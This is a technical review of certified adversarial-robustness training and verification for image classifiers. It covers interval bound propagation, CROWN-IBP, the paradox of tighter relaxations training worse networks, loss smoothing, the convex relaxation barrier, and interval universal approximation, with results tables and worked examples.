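Gowal and colleagues avoid one such loss by merging the last layer with the margin calculation. Suppose the true class's logit in the example is 3.5 + z1 and the rival's is 2·z1 + z2. Bounding the logits separately gives at least 3.5 for the true class and at most 6 for the rival, which guarantees only that the margin is at least −2.5. Subtracting the formulas first gives 3.5 − z1 − z2 again, which has a tighter lower bound of −0.5. On a small MNIST network at radius 0.4, merging the layer lowered the certified error by almost four percentage points.

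Each affine layer needs two matrix products instead of one, so computing all the bounds takes about as long as two ordinary forward passes, compared with hundreds for Wong and Kolter's exact dual sweep.

### Training on boxes

Earlier in 2018, Matthew Mirman, Timon Gehr and Martin Vechev had trained networks on both intervals and zonotopes with a method called DiffAI. A zonotope represents each neuron as a centre plus multiples of unknowns between −1 and 1 that the neurons share. This sharing retains the dependence on x1 and x2 that a box loses. Earlier researchers had generally concluded that such tighter relaxations were necessary for good certificates. Gowal and colleagues argued that intervals were enough, provided the training procedure was right.

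Their loss has two parts:

L = κ · (loss on the unaltered image) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the worst-case logits)

The worst-case logits combine the lower bound for the true class with the upper bounds for the others. Training begins with κ = 1, which is ordinary training, and lowers κ to 1/2 or 0. Meanwhile, the radius rises slowly from 0 to its full value. Raising the radius slowly is essential because intervals can grow enormously as they pass through an untrained deep network. When Gowal and colleagues skipped this step on MNIST at radius 0.4, every network failed to train, and none exceeded 11.35% accuracy.

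They also found it useful to train at a larger radius than the one they meant to certify. Their MNIST results at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 all came from a single network trained at 0.4.

IBP's speed made larger networks and more tuning possible. On the small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 with IBP, 8.5 with adversarial training and two minutes with Wong and colleagues' random projections. Gowal and colleagues used three network designs on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, the largest with 230,000 hidden units. They couldn't run linear-programming training on the largest, so they used the two smaller ones for that comparison.

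They certified the finished networks with the MILP verifier, allowing ten minutes per image and falling back on a linear program when time ran out. The table gives certified errors, except in the last column.

| Dataset and radius | Earlier published figure | Linear-programming training, rerun | IBP training | Clean error with IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 3.67% | 3.01% | 2.23% | 1.06% |
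| MNIST, 0.3 | 19.32% | 26.92% | 8.05% | 1.66% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 37.56% | 37.96% | 37.60% | 14.82% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 46.11% | 49.96% | 49.98% | 29.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.22% | 79.21% | 67.96% | 50.51% |

Wong and colleagues obtained the earlier figures of 3.67%, 46.11% and 78.22% without cascades. Kai Xiao, Vincent Tjeng and colleagues obtained the 19.32% by penalising unstable neurons during training so that a MILP verifier would finish quickly. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the IBP paper, obtained the 37.56% by training a second network to find good dual solutions.

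At radius 0.3 on MNIST, IBP cut the certified error by more than half and had a clean error of 1.66%, compared with 13.52% for the rerun of linear-programming training. IBP had no such advantage at the smallest radii. It tied with linear-programming training on SVHN, and on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 it trailed Wong and colleagues' published ResNet by almost four points.

Gowal and colleagues also trained a network with 1.8 million hidden units on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. At radius 1/255 its certified error was 93.87%, which is better than the 99.9% expected from guessing among a thousand classes. But it misclassified 84.04% of the unaltered images, compared with 48.84% for an ordinarily trained network.

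### Did the CIFAR-10 figure hold up?

The improvement from 78.22% to 67.96% at 8/255 overstates what intervals contributed. Dvijotham and colleagues had already reported 73.33%, though at a slightly smaller radius of 7.65/255. After corresponding with Gowal's group, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) also reported in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that the 67.96% network was trained with an additional loss computed on PGD attacks. Without that loss, the certified error was 72.91%.

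Their own reruns of IBP at this radius gave between 70.81% and 72.68%, depending on the schedule for κ. Gowal and Robert Stanforth worked on both papers, so the second is not a fully independent check. The original result also took 3,200 passes through the training data on 32 of Google's specialised chips. A run of 350 passes with smaller batches reached 71.70%. Plain IBP therefore improved on linear-programming training by about six to eight points at 8/255, still a substantial gain for a looser bound.

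### Intervals on the way in, lines on the way back

Zhang and colleagues found plain IBP unstable because its bounds are wide early in training. Their method, CROWN-IBP, combines IBP with CROWN, a linear bound whose lower line for each unstable neuron has slope 0 or 1. Most of CROWN's computation goes into bounding the hidden neurons, since each one needs its own backward pass. CROWN-IBP gets those bounds from a single interval pass and runs CROWN backwards only from the margins. For n neurons per layer, L layers and K classes, this reduces the time per image from order Ln²(Ln + K) to order Ln²K, or about K times one forward pass.

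In the two-neuron example, the interval bounds of −2 and 2 on the pre-activations are exact. The backward pass then gives a margin of 0.5, the same as the linear program. In deeper networks, the interval bounds are wider than CROWN's own, so the lines fit the ReLU less closely.

The training loss uses a weighted average of the two bounds on the margin:

(1 − β) · (interval bound) + β · (CROWN-IBP bound)

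An average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound. In most experiments, β, the weight on the linear bound, fell from 1 to 0 as the radius increased, so the linear bound stabilized early training and the final stage used only interval bounds. Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout only on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

They used the largest network design from Gowal and colleagues and compared the two methods under several schedules for κ. The certified errors below are the lowest that each method achieved.

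| Dataset and radius | IBP | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.75% | 2.24% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.47% | 7.02% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 14.80% | 12.06% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.19% | 46.03% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70.81% | 66.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 78.12% | 76.80% |

These figures come from the fast bounds, so some are higher than a MILP verifier would give. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP matched the certified error of Wong and colleagues' ResNet, 46.11%, with a lower clean error of 28.48%. Training on the linear bound to the end helped at this radius, but Zhang and colleagues chose to phase it out at the larger radii.

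### Networks adapt to the bound

Interval bounds are loose on ordinary networks, but training a network on them can make them tight for that network. Gowal and colleagues compared the certified errors from intervals and from a MILP verifier on the same networks. These were 8.21% and 8.05% on MNIST at 0.3, and 68.44% and 67.96% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where intervals gave 55.88% and the MILP verifier gave 49.98%.

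The two-neuron example shows one way this can happen. Its interval bound is loose because the two neurons' x2 terms have opposite signs. A network with the single neuron max(0, 2·x1) and the margin 3.5 − z has the same true smallest margin of 1.5, and IBP finds it exactly because the network has no terms that cancel. Gradient descent on the interval loss favours weights that avoid such cancellation.

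A network adapts to the specific bound used to train it. Zhang and colleagues trained small convolutional networks with IBP, then certified them with bounds that are normally much tighter.

| Dataset and radius | Intervals | CROWN | Wong and Kolter's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 5.83% | 7.05% | 8.90% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 10.68% | 65.26% | 97.77% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 58.75% | 60.83% | 62.94% |
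| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.34% | 82.68% | 91.44% |

On the MNIST network at 0.3, Wong and Kolter's bound certified almost none of the images, although intervals had certified nearly 90% of them. This is because both linear bounds use a single line below each unstable ReLU, and that line can fall below zero, whereas the interval lower bound on a ReLU's output is never negative. The full linear program doesn't have this weakness, because each triangle lies inside the corresponding interval box. If its pre-activation bounds are at least as tight as IBP's, the program can't do worse than IBP.

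A network with one weight makes the difference easy to see. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, use

y = max(0, x + w) + 1

with x between −1 and 1. For any w from −1 to 1, the smallest possible output is 1, and intervals give exactly that. Wong and Kolter's slope gives (1 + w²)/2, which is only 0.5 at w = 0. CROWN gives 1 when w is at most 0, but only w when w is positive. "Tighter" in this literature usually means tighter on average on ordinarily trained networks, and on particular networks the order can reverse.

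Networks adapt to the bounds they are trained with, so loose bounds needn't prevent good certificates. In a related result, Maximilian Baader and colleagues proved in 2020 that networks with precise interval certificates can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like. But adaptation doesn't explain why interval bounds should train better networks than linear bounds, since Tjeng and colleagues' exact results showed that networks trained on linear bounds adapt to those too.

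Zhang and colleagues suggested that linear bounds constrain the weights too much at large radii. They raised the radius from 0 to 0.3 while training a small MNIST network and tracked the size of the weights in its second layer. With Wong and colleagues' method, the weights stopped growing and then began to shrink at a radius of about 0.2, around when the certified error started to climb. With CROWN-IBP, they kept growing. Gowal and colleagues similarly found that linear-programming training produced the sparsest filters of the methods they compared, although IBP's were also sparse. These observations fit the suggestion but don't show why a tighter bound should penalise weights more heavily than a looser one.

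### The paradox of certified training

Jovanović and colleagues compared five relaxations on the same networks, so IBP gained no advantage from its speed. One relaxation, the hybrid box, exactly tracks the dependence between neurons while they are stable and uses an interval for the output of each unstable neuron. Its bounds are provably never looser than IBP's.

The hybrid box is always at least as tight as IBP, so with the same weights it certifies at least as many examples. This includes the weights for which IBP certifies the most, so the hybrid box's best possible result can't be worse than IBP's. If training with the hybrid box still produces a worse network, gradient descent must have failed to find the better weights. This argument doesn't apply to CROWN or to Wong and Kolter's bound, both of which can be looser than IBP.

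The table shows certified errors for convolutional networks, each certified with the relaxation used to train it. Jovanović and colleagues measured tightness on an MNIST network trained in the ordinary way. For each relaxation, they plotted the share of images it certified at each radius and took the area under the curve. The columns on jumps and curvature describe the bound as a function of the weights.

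| Relaxation | Tightness | Jumps | Strong curvature | MNIST, 0.3 | Fashion-MNIST, 0.3 | SVHN, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | no | no | 13.2% | 48.0% | 71.1% | 71.0% |
| Hybrid box | 1.76 | yes | no | 16.3% | 52.9% | 76.4% | 80.0% |
| CROWN-IBP bound alone | 2.15 | yes | yes | 24.6% | 60.0% | 72.5% | 75.7% |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 3.00 | no | yes | 30.2% | 66.0% | 75.5% | 77.2% |
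| CROWN | 3.36 | yes | yes | 29.8% | 68.5% | 76.6% | out of memory |

IBP has the lowest certified error in every column. In two further comparisons with fully connected networks, it came first on MNIST and a close second to the CROWN-IBP bound on Fashion-MNIST. The hybrid box does worse than IBP everywhere, so at least for that relaxation, the search for weights causes the higher error.

Jovanović and colleagues propose that two properties make the search hard. The first is discontinuity, which means that a relaxation's output bounds can jump as the weights change. In the one-weight network, CROWN's bound is 1 at w = 0 and falls to almost 0 as soon as w becomes positive, because the slope of its lower line switches from 0 to 1. If training starts from w = 0.1 and tries to raise the bound, the gradient points towards increasing w, which improves the bound only gradually. A small step in the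 other direction would restore the bound to 1 at once, but the gradient doesn't reflect this jump because it describes only the slope at w = 0.1.

The hybrid box's bound jumps when a neuron becomes stable. Consider the difference between two identical neurons, each computing max(0, x + w) for x between −1 and 1. The true difference is always 0. While the neurons are unstable, the hybrid box treats their outputs as independent and gives a lower bound of −1 − w, which approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 both neurons are always on, so the hybrid box cancels their outputs exactly and the bound jumps to 0. Jovanović and colleagues prove that the bounds of IBP and of Wong and Kolter's method never jump.

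The second property is sensitivity. Move the first layer's weights a distance δ along the gradient and write each output bound as a ratio of polynomials in δ. The sensitivity is the highest degree that can occur. For IBP and the hybrid box it is 1, so between kinks the bound is a straight line. The linear relaxations use the slope u/(u − l), a fraction whose top and bottom both depend on the weights. Adding many fractions with different denominators gives polynomials of high degree, and every further layer multiplies the degree again. For a network with M neurons per layer and B blocks of one ReLU layer and one affine layer after the first such block, the degree can reach

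2 · 3ᴮ · Mᴮ⁺¹

With two hidden layers of 100 neurons, B is 1 and the upper limit on the degree is 60,000. Functions of high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck, but the actual bound may be much simpler than this limit suggests.

A little of this curvature appears even in the one-weight network, where Wong and Kolter's bound is (1 + w²)/2 while the interval bound is constant.

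### Do jumps and curvature explain the results?

Measurements during training support part of the account. The hybrid box's loss had many jumps at the start, when neurons were still becoming stable, and fewer later. The jumps persisted in CROWN's loss because more of its neurons stayed unstable. Wong and Kolter's bound was already highly sensitive early in training. Jovanović and colleagues repeated some of the comparisons with other starting weights, optimisers, learning rates and penalties on the weights, and reached the same conclusions.

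But the two properties don't predict how the relaxations rank. The CROWN-IBP bound has both defects, yet it did better in all six comparisons with Wong and Kolter's bound, which has only one. Compared with the hybrid box, which also has only one, it did better in four cases and worse in two. IBP is the only one of the five relaxations with neither defect, so many other differences between IBP and the rest would fit the main finding equally well.

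An experiment with deliberately damaged versions of IBP is better evidence, because it changes little else. In the continuous version, Jovanović and colleagues widened every interval by a fixed amount before each ReLU. In the other versions, they widened it by an amount that jumped as the weights changed but never exceeded the fixed one, so the bounds were tighter. A setting controlled how often the amount jumped. With a maximum widening of 2 on MNIST at radius 0.3, the continuous version had a certified error of 26.6%. The version with the fewest jumps had 21.7%, so the benefit of tighter bounds outweighed the harm from a few jumps. The error rose to 32.0% with 100 times as many jumps and 75.1% with 300 times as many, and training failed completely with 1,000 times as many. Frequent jumps can therefore ruin training by themselves, but the experiment doesn't establish that CROWN's loss jumps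 often enough to do so.

Jovanović and colleagues also tried to improve the tighter relaxations, but each change tended to worsen another property. For instance, fixing the slope of CROWN's lower line at 1 removes the switch between slopes, but the bound then jumps at the point where a neuron becomes always off. Using the same line for neurons that are always off removes that jump but makes the bounds much looser. Both variants trained worse than CROWN, and none of the modified relaxations beat IBP.

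### Smoothing the loss

If tighter bounds train worse networks because of the shape of the loss, then smoothing the loss should let them train better networks than looser bounds do. Balauca, Müller and colleagues tested this in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024). They also draw on a 2021 paper by Sungyoon Lee and colleagues, who attributed the problem to a lack of smoothness, meaning that the loss varies too much along the path training takes. Jovanović and colleagues object that Lee's theory assumes a limit on how fast the loss can change with the weights. The losses for CROWN, the CROWN-IBP bound and the hybrid box have jumps, so they have no such limit and the theory doesn't cover them.

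Gaussian smoothing replaces the loss at each setting of the weights θ with its average over random changes to them:

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + e), where each entry of e is a normal random number with standard deviation σ

Balauca and colleagues prove that, unless the original loss grows extremely fast, the smoothed loss has no jumps and has derivatives of every order. Smoothing also makes each local optimum shallower. On a small convolutional network, a σ of 0.000001 left a bad local minimum in CROWN's loss, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005 flattened the loss so much that the useful minimum also vanished.

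The one-weight network shows how averaging over random weight changes affects a jump in the bound. At w = 0.1, CROWN's bound has a slope of +1, which moves training away from the better values at or below zero. With σ = 0.1, about one random change in six takes w below zero, where the bound is 1. The averaged bound therefore has a slope of about −1.6 at w = 0.1, so training moves w toward the better values.

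Nobody can compute the average exactly for a real network. Balauca and colleagues first estimate it with a method called PGPE, which tries random changes to the weights in opposite pairs and moves towards those that lower the loss. It compares the values of the loss and needs no gradients, so it registers jumps. They trained a small convolutional network with ordinary gradients and with PGPE, then certified every result with the same complete verifier. The table gives certified errors. (Their paper uses the name DeepPoly for the CROWN relaxation, which is mathematically the same.)

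| Dataset and radius | IBP, ordinary gradients | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, ordinary gradients | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 8.77% | 12.98% | 9.96% | 8.47% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 22.77% | 26.00% | 33.31% | 25.72% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 62.31% | 65.91% | 63.28% | 61.05% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 74.28% | 78.25% | 77.03% | 77.81% |

IBP beats CROWN in all four rows with ordinary gradients, and the order reverses in all four with PGPE, as the account predicts. But part of the reversal comes from IBP getting three to four points worse. At the larger radii, CROWN's lead under PGPE is less than half a point, and IBP with ordinary gradients still gives the best result. At 8/255, smoothing doesn't help CROWN.

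PGPE smooths crudely, which may hide some of the benefit. With 256 trial networks per step, it can test for improvement in only 128 directions, while even a small network has many thousands of weights. The runs were also short because each step takes a lot of computation. The results are harder to compare because the PGPE runs started from networks already trained against attacks, while the ordinary runs started from random weights chosen to suit intervals. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large radii require the stronger regularisation that intervals impose.

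Their second method, randomised gradient smoothing, averages gradients computed at randomly perturbed weights. Two samples per step were enough, so it ran up to 40 times faster than PGPE and could train somewhat larger networks. On a five-layer network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the certified error was 54.64% with IBP, 46.84% with CROWN and ordinary gradients, and 45.09% with CROWN and averaged gradients. On MNIST at 0.1, the errors were 4.18%, 4.05% and 2.85%, in the same order. A wider version of the CIFAR-10 network reached 40.66% with averaged gradients, below the 44.01% that IBP achieved on a network with about fourteen times as many parameters.

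These gains are harder to attribute to removing jumps. In the one-weight network, CROWN's gradient is 0 to the left of the jump and 1 to the right. Averaging gradients around w = 0.1 therefore gives about +0.84, which still points the wrong way, because no single gradient reflects the jump. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't provably follow the smoothed loss when the original has jumps. The improvement could come from smoothing out curvature or from the regularising effect of the random weight changes, and the experiments don't separate the two.

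Looser bounds train better networks mainly at large radii, and at small ones a tighter bound can win if there is enough compute to train with it. In the CIFAR-10 result, CROWN beat intervals by nearly eight points on the five-layer network, even with ordinary, unsmoothed gradients. Wong and colleagues' lead at 2/255 and Zhang and colleagues' decision to keep the linear bound at that radius support the same conclusion. Jovanović and colleagues ran their main comparisons at 0.3 and 8/255, where intervals do best. CROWN training was still infeasible for the largest network in Balauca and colleagues' tables, which has 17 million parameters.

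Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, still cite the optimisation account to explain why tighter relaxations train worse networks, and they build their own method on intervals combined with attacks. They also cite a finding by Yuhao Mao and colleagues that IBP-based training brings interval bounds closer to the best possible ones, while other training does not. The two explanations are compatible, and Balauca and colleagues say it is unknown whether jumps, roughness and sensitivity are the only causes.

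## What is the convex relaxation barrier?

By 2019 researchers had published several fast verifiers. Some passed linear bounds through the network and others solved dual problems. Salman and colleagues showed that almost all of them approximate the same convex problem, which relaxes each layer's nonlinearity separately. Solving that problem exactly, with the tightest relaxation for every layer, gives the best bound that any verifier of this kind can reach. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier, and they used more than 22 years of processor time to measure how far it is from the network's true robustness.

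### One problem behind many verifiers

The exact problem is to minimise the margin over every input in the ball, subject to the network's own equations. If σ is a neuron's nonlinearity, the framework replaces the equation z = σ(ẑ) with

g(ẑ) ≤ z ≤ h(ẑ)

Here g is a convex function that lies on or below σ between the neuron's pre-activation bounds, and h is a concave function that lies on or above σ there. The tightest relaxation uses the highest possible g and the lowest possible h. For a ReLU, this relaxation is the triangle. For a smooth curve such as tanh, its boundary is partly straight and partly the curve itself.

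A verifier doesn't need a solver if it bounds each neuron's output with only one line below and one above. It substitutes these lines for the outputs, layer by layer, until the bound on the margin is a linear function of the pixels. This gives the same bound as Wong and Kolter's backward pass when both use the same slopes.

For an unstable ReLU, the upper line is always the long side of the triangle, with slope u/(u − l). The verifiers differ in which lower line they use.

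| Verifier | Slope of the lower line at an unstable neuron |
|---|---|
| Fast-Lin, DeepZ, Neurify, Wong and Kolter's Algorithm 1 | u/(u − l), parallel to the upper line |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | 0 or 1, depending on the neuron's bounds |
| Wong and Kolter's Theorem 1 | any α from 0 to 1 |
| Full linear program | both 0 and 1 at once |

These methods have different origins. Gagandeep Singh and colleagues, for example, derived DeepZ and DeepPoly from abstract interpretation, a technique for proving facts about programs by tracking sets of possible values. Yet DeepZ gives the same bounds as Fast-Lin, and DeepPoly gives the same bounds as CROWN. The remaining differences are outside the relaxation. For instance, DeepZ and DeepPoly account for the computer's rounding errors, and Neurify also searches for counterexamples.

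Interval arithmetic also fits into the framework. It substitutes back through a single layer, then treats the resulting bounds as a new input box. The preliminary paper *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) describes an algorithm with a setting for how many layers it substitutes each bound back through. With no linear substitution, the algorithm is interval arithmetic. If it substitutes only the last layer's bounds back to the input, it is CROWN-IBP, and if it does so for every layer's bounds, it is Fast-Lin or CROWN. The algorithm also keeps the tighter of the interval and linear bounds at every neuron, so the additional computation never loosens a bound.

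### Why the dual doesn't give a better bound

Wong and Kolter relaxed the ReLUs and then took the dual. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) took the dual of the exact problem, with the true ReLUs still in it. Their method multiplies the error in each of the network's equations by a number, called a Lagrange multiplier, and adds the results to the margin. A real input satisfies every equation, so the added terms are zero. The minimum of the new objective therefore can't exceed the true smallest margin, whatever the multipliers are.

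Salman and colleagues prove two theorems that together show this dual gives no tighter bounds than the triangle relaxation, even though it never replaces a ReLU with a triangle.

- Theorem 4.1: suppose that g and h have finite Lipschitz constants between the pre-activation bounds, which means that there is a limit to how steep they are. Then the best dual bound for the relaxed problem equals the relaxed problem's minimum.
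- Theorem 4.2: suppose that every nonlinear layer is non-interactive, meaning that no input to the layer affects more than one of its outputs, and that g and h are the tightest possible. Then the dual of the exact problem and the dual of the relaxed problem have the same best bound.

A ReLU layer is non-interactive because each output depends only on its own pre-activation. A max-pooling layer is also non-interactive if its windows don't overlap. The combined result also covers sigmoid, tanh, step functions and polynomials.

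For ReLU networks, neither theorem was entirely new. The relaxed problem is then a linear program, for which the best dual bound always equals the minimum, and Dvijotham and colleagues had already proved the ReLU case of Theorem 4.2. Salman and colleagues' contribution was to extend the results to other nonlinearities. Results like Theorem 4.1 are usually proved with Slater's condition, which requires a point that satisfies every inequality strictly. Such a point may not exist here. Suppose a ReLU neuron has zero weights and a bias of −1, and the verifier has given it loose bounds of −1 and 1. Its pre-activation can only be −1, where g and h are both 0, so no output lies strictly between them. Salman and colleagues instead prove that small changes to the constraints can lower the minimum only by a proportionate amount.

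### A robust point that no such verifier can certify

The two-neuron example shows what the theorems rule out. It has z1 = max(0, x1 + x2), z2 = max(0, x1 − x2) and inputs between −1 and 1. The margin 2.5 − z1 − z2 has a true minimum of 0.5, but the best triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.5.

In Dvijotham and colleagues' dual, the best price on each equation that links a pre-activation to the inputs is 1/2. The minimisation then splits into separate parts. Each neuron contributes the minimum of

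ẑ/2 − max(0, ẑ)  for ẑ between −2 and 2

which is −1. The inputs contribute the minimum of −x1, which is also −1. The bound is therefore 2.5 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, the same as for the triangles.

This is because each neuron's part is a linear function of ẑ and z, minimised over the bent line of the ReLU. A linear function on that line takes its lowest value at one of the two ends or at the bend. Those three points are the corners of the triangle, and a linear function on a triangle also takes its lowest value at a corner, so replacing the line with the triangle doesn't change the minimum. The same holds for other nonlinearities, because a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the smallest convex set that contains it.

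No method in the framework can therefore certify this point, whatever slopes or dual variables it uses. Tighter pre-activation bounds wouldn't help here, because −2 and 2 are already exact, but they might in other networks. The theorems compare methods that use the same pre-activation bounds, so a verifier that gets tighter bounds from outside the framework can improve on a layer-by-layer relaxation.

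The error in the example comes from relaxing the layer over a box. The framework bounds each pre-activation separately between −2 and 2, so it allows every point in a square. But the inputs can produce only the points where |ẑ1| + |ẑ2| is at most 2, which form a diamond with half the square's area. The program's solution combines two corners of the square that no input can reach.

Salman and colleagues name two other sources of error. Loose bounds in an early layer loosen the bounds of later layers, which may matter most in very deep networks. Each unstable ReLU also adds its own error. A method that reduces any of the three sources may get past the barrier. In this example, the semidefinite program does so with a bound of 0.09.

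### Solving the relaxed problem exactly

The barrier matters in practice only if it is far from the true answer. If existing verifiers are also far below the barrier, then better algorithms for the same problem would still be worthwhile. To measure both distances on ReLU networks, Salman and colleagues compared three procedures:

- LP-GREEDY uses Wong and Kolter's fast algorithm for both the pre-activation bounds and the margins.
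- LP-LAST uses the fast algorithm for the pre-activation bounds and a solver for the margins.
- LP-ALL uses a solver for every pre-activation bound and every margin, so its result is the barrier itself.

LP-ALL is far too slow for ordinary use. Salman and colleagues estimate that a network with 10,000 neurons needs roughly 100,000 linear programs for ten MNIST images. At 10 seconds each, that takes about 11 days on one processor. The whole study needed around 100 million programs, which they ran on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes. The programs within a layer are independent, so the nodes could solve them in parallel.

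The first experiment measured certified error on the MNIST test set for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Salman and colleagues also ran Tjeng and colleagues' MILP verifier with a one-hour time limit. Where the verifier ran out of time, the table gives a range for the true error.

| Training | Radius ε | Clean error | True worst-case error (MILP) | Certified error: LP-ALL | Certified error: LP-GREEDY |
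|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 2.05% | 10.16% to 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 2.05% | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| PGD | 0.03 | 1.53% | 4.18% to 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| PGD | 0.05 | 1.62% | 6.11% to 11.38% | 23.29% | 33.09% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 3.33% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Linear-programming bound | 0.1 | 4.09% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
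| Linear-programming bound | 0.2 | 15.72% | 36.33% | 37.50% | 41.67% |
| Linear-programming bound | 0.3 | 39.22% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |
| Linear-programming bound | 0.4 | 67.97% | 83.17% | 83.62% | 87.89% |

For the PGD-trained network at 0.1, LP-ALL's certified error was still at least 27 percentage points above the true error. The gap was similar for a PGD-trained network with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons. LP-ALL's certified error for that network was 60.14%, while the true error was at most 30.81%.

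Salman and colleagues conclude that exact solutions don't significantly close the gap. This holds for the PGD-trained network at 0.1, where exact solutions removed at most about a quarter of the gap. At 0.03, they removed over a third. For the networks trained on the linear-programming bound at 0.2 or more, they removed most of the gap, and LP-ALL came within 1.2 points of the true error. The barrier matters little for these networks, but they misclassify between 16% and 68% of unaltered digits.

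The second experiment looked for the smallest change to an image that makes the network misclassify it. PGD gives an upper limit on its size, because any successful attack shows that a change of that size is enough. The linear programs give a lower limit, the largest radius at which they can certify the image. This experiment included convolutional networks and CIFAR-10. The table shows the average radius for the small convolutional MNIST network that Wong and Kolter had used.

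| Training | LP-GREEDY | LP-LAST | LP-ALL | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.019 | 0.053 |
| PGD | 0.073 | 0.077 | 0.086 | 0.155 |
| Linear-programming bound | 0.153 | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.227 |

For MNIST networks trained normally or against PGD, the smallest successful attack was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the radius that the programs could certify. The widest gaps were in fully connected networks with nine hidden layers and in one of the deeper convolutional networks. For networks trained on the linear-programming bound, the ratio was below 1.5. On CIFAR-10, the paper reports ratios of 1.5 to 2 for all types of training, although its median gaps for LP-ALL imply a range of about 1.3 to 2.1. Untrained networks with random weights had similar gaps, so ordinary training doesn't create the looseness.

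These distances are weaker evidence than the error rates because they come from only ten images per dataset. The true smallest change lies somewhere between the two limits, so part of each gap may come from PGD missing a smaller attack. The search for the largest certified radius was also coarse for LP-LAST and LP-ALL, stopping within 5% of LP-GREEDY's answer, so it could miss small improvements. The error rates come from the full MNIST test set and an exact verifier, but they cover only small, fully connected networks. The paper does not report the certified error of LP-ALL for a convolutional network or for CIFAR-10.

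### Can training avoid the barrier?

Salman and colleagues caution that certified training aims to produce a network with low certified error, and that it may find networks on which the relaxation happens to be tight. They cite interval training, which had already achieved the best certified errors with a looser bound. Tang's analysis also suggests that the tightness of linear bounds depends heavily on the trained network.

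They also say that tighter estimates should "without a doubt" lead to better results in all cases. This is true for a finished network, because a tighter bound certifies at least as many images, but it was wrong about training. Jovanović and colleagues later found that networks trained with tighter bounds usually had higher certified errors than those trained with interval bounds.

The barrier depends on how a network computes its function. Suppose we replace the example's margin, 2.5 − z1 − z2, with

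0.5 + max(0, 2 − z1 − z2)

Inside the ball, z1 + z2 is never more than 2, so the two formulas give the same margin. But the new ReLU can't output less than 0 in the triangle relaxation or in interval arithmetic, so adding this one neuron lets both methods find the exact minimum of 0.5, which removes the barrier at this point.

However, the margin is now at least 0.5 for every input, so the network never chooses the rival class. A useful classifier needs tight bounds around many images and must still tell the classes apart. In the first experiment, the networks with the tightest bounds were also the least accurate, so it is unclear whether any network can have both tight bounds and high accuracy. Researchers have addressed this question with several theorems about which functions a network can compute while its bounds remain tight.

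### What intervals can certify

Baader, Mirman and Vechev give a positive answer for intervals in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019). Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and let η be any positive number. Then there is a finite ReLU network whose interval bounds for every box B in the region satisfy

[min f + η, max f − η] ⊆ interval bounds ⊆ [min f − η, max f + η]

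where the minimum and maximum are over B. The second inclusion is the one that matters for certificates, because it guarantees that the bounds extend beyond the true range of f by at most η.

The classical approximation theorem for neural networks doesn't imply this, because two networks can compute the same function and have very different interval bounds. Consider the function that equals 1 up to x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. Two ways to write it are

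1 − max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1)  and  max(0, 1 − max(0, x))

For x between 0 and 2, the true range is 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic gives −1 to 2 for the first formula and exactly 0 to 1 for the second. In the second, the inner ReLU cuts off everything above 1 and the outer one cuts off everything below 0.

The proof constructs the network explicitly, but it isn't a training method. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues found a more efficient construction in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) and extended the result to a wider class of activation functions. They also showed that two hidden layers are enough. However, they proved that converting an arbitrary network into one with tight interval bounds is NP-hard.

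Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove impossibility results in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. Corollary 5.12 concerns three points on a line, with −2 and 2 labelled negative and 0 labelled positive. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so intervals of any radius below 1 around them don't overlap. They prove that no feedforward ReLU network has interval certificates for all three points at every radius below 1.

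The proof uses their Theorem 5.10, which states that if a network gives the same output at several points, then some box strictly inside the smallest box around those points has interval bounds that include that output. A network that is robust at every radius below 1 must be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity its output is 0 at both −1 and 1. By the theorem, some interval strictly between −1 and 1 has bounds that include 0, so the certificate for the middle point fails at some radius below 1.

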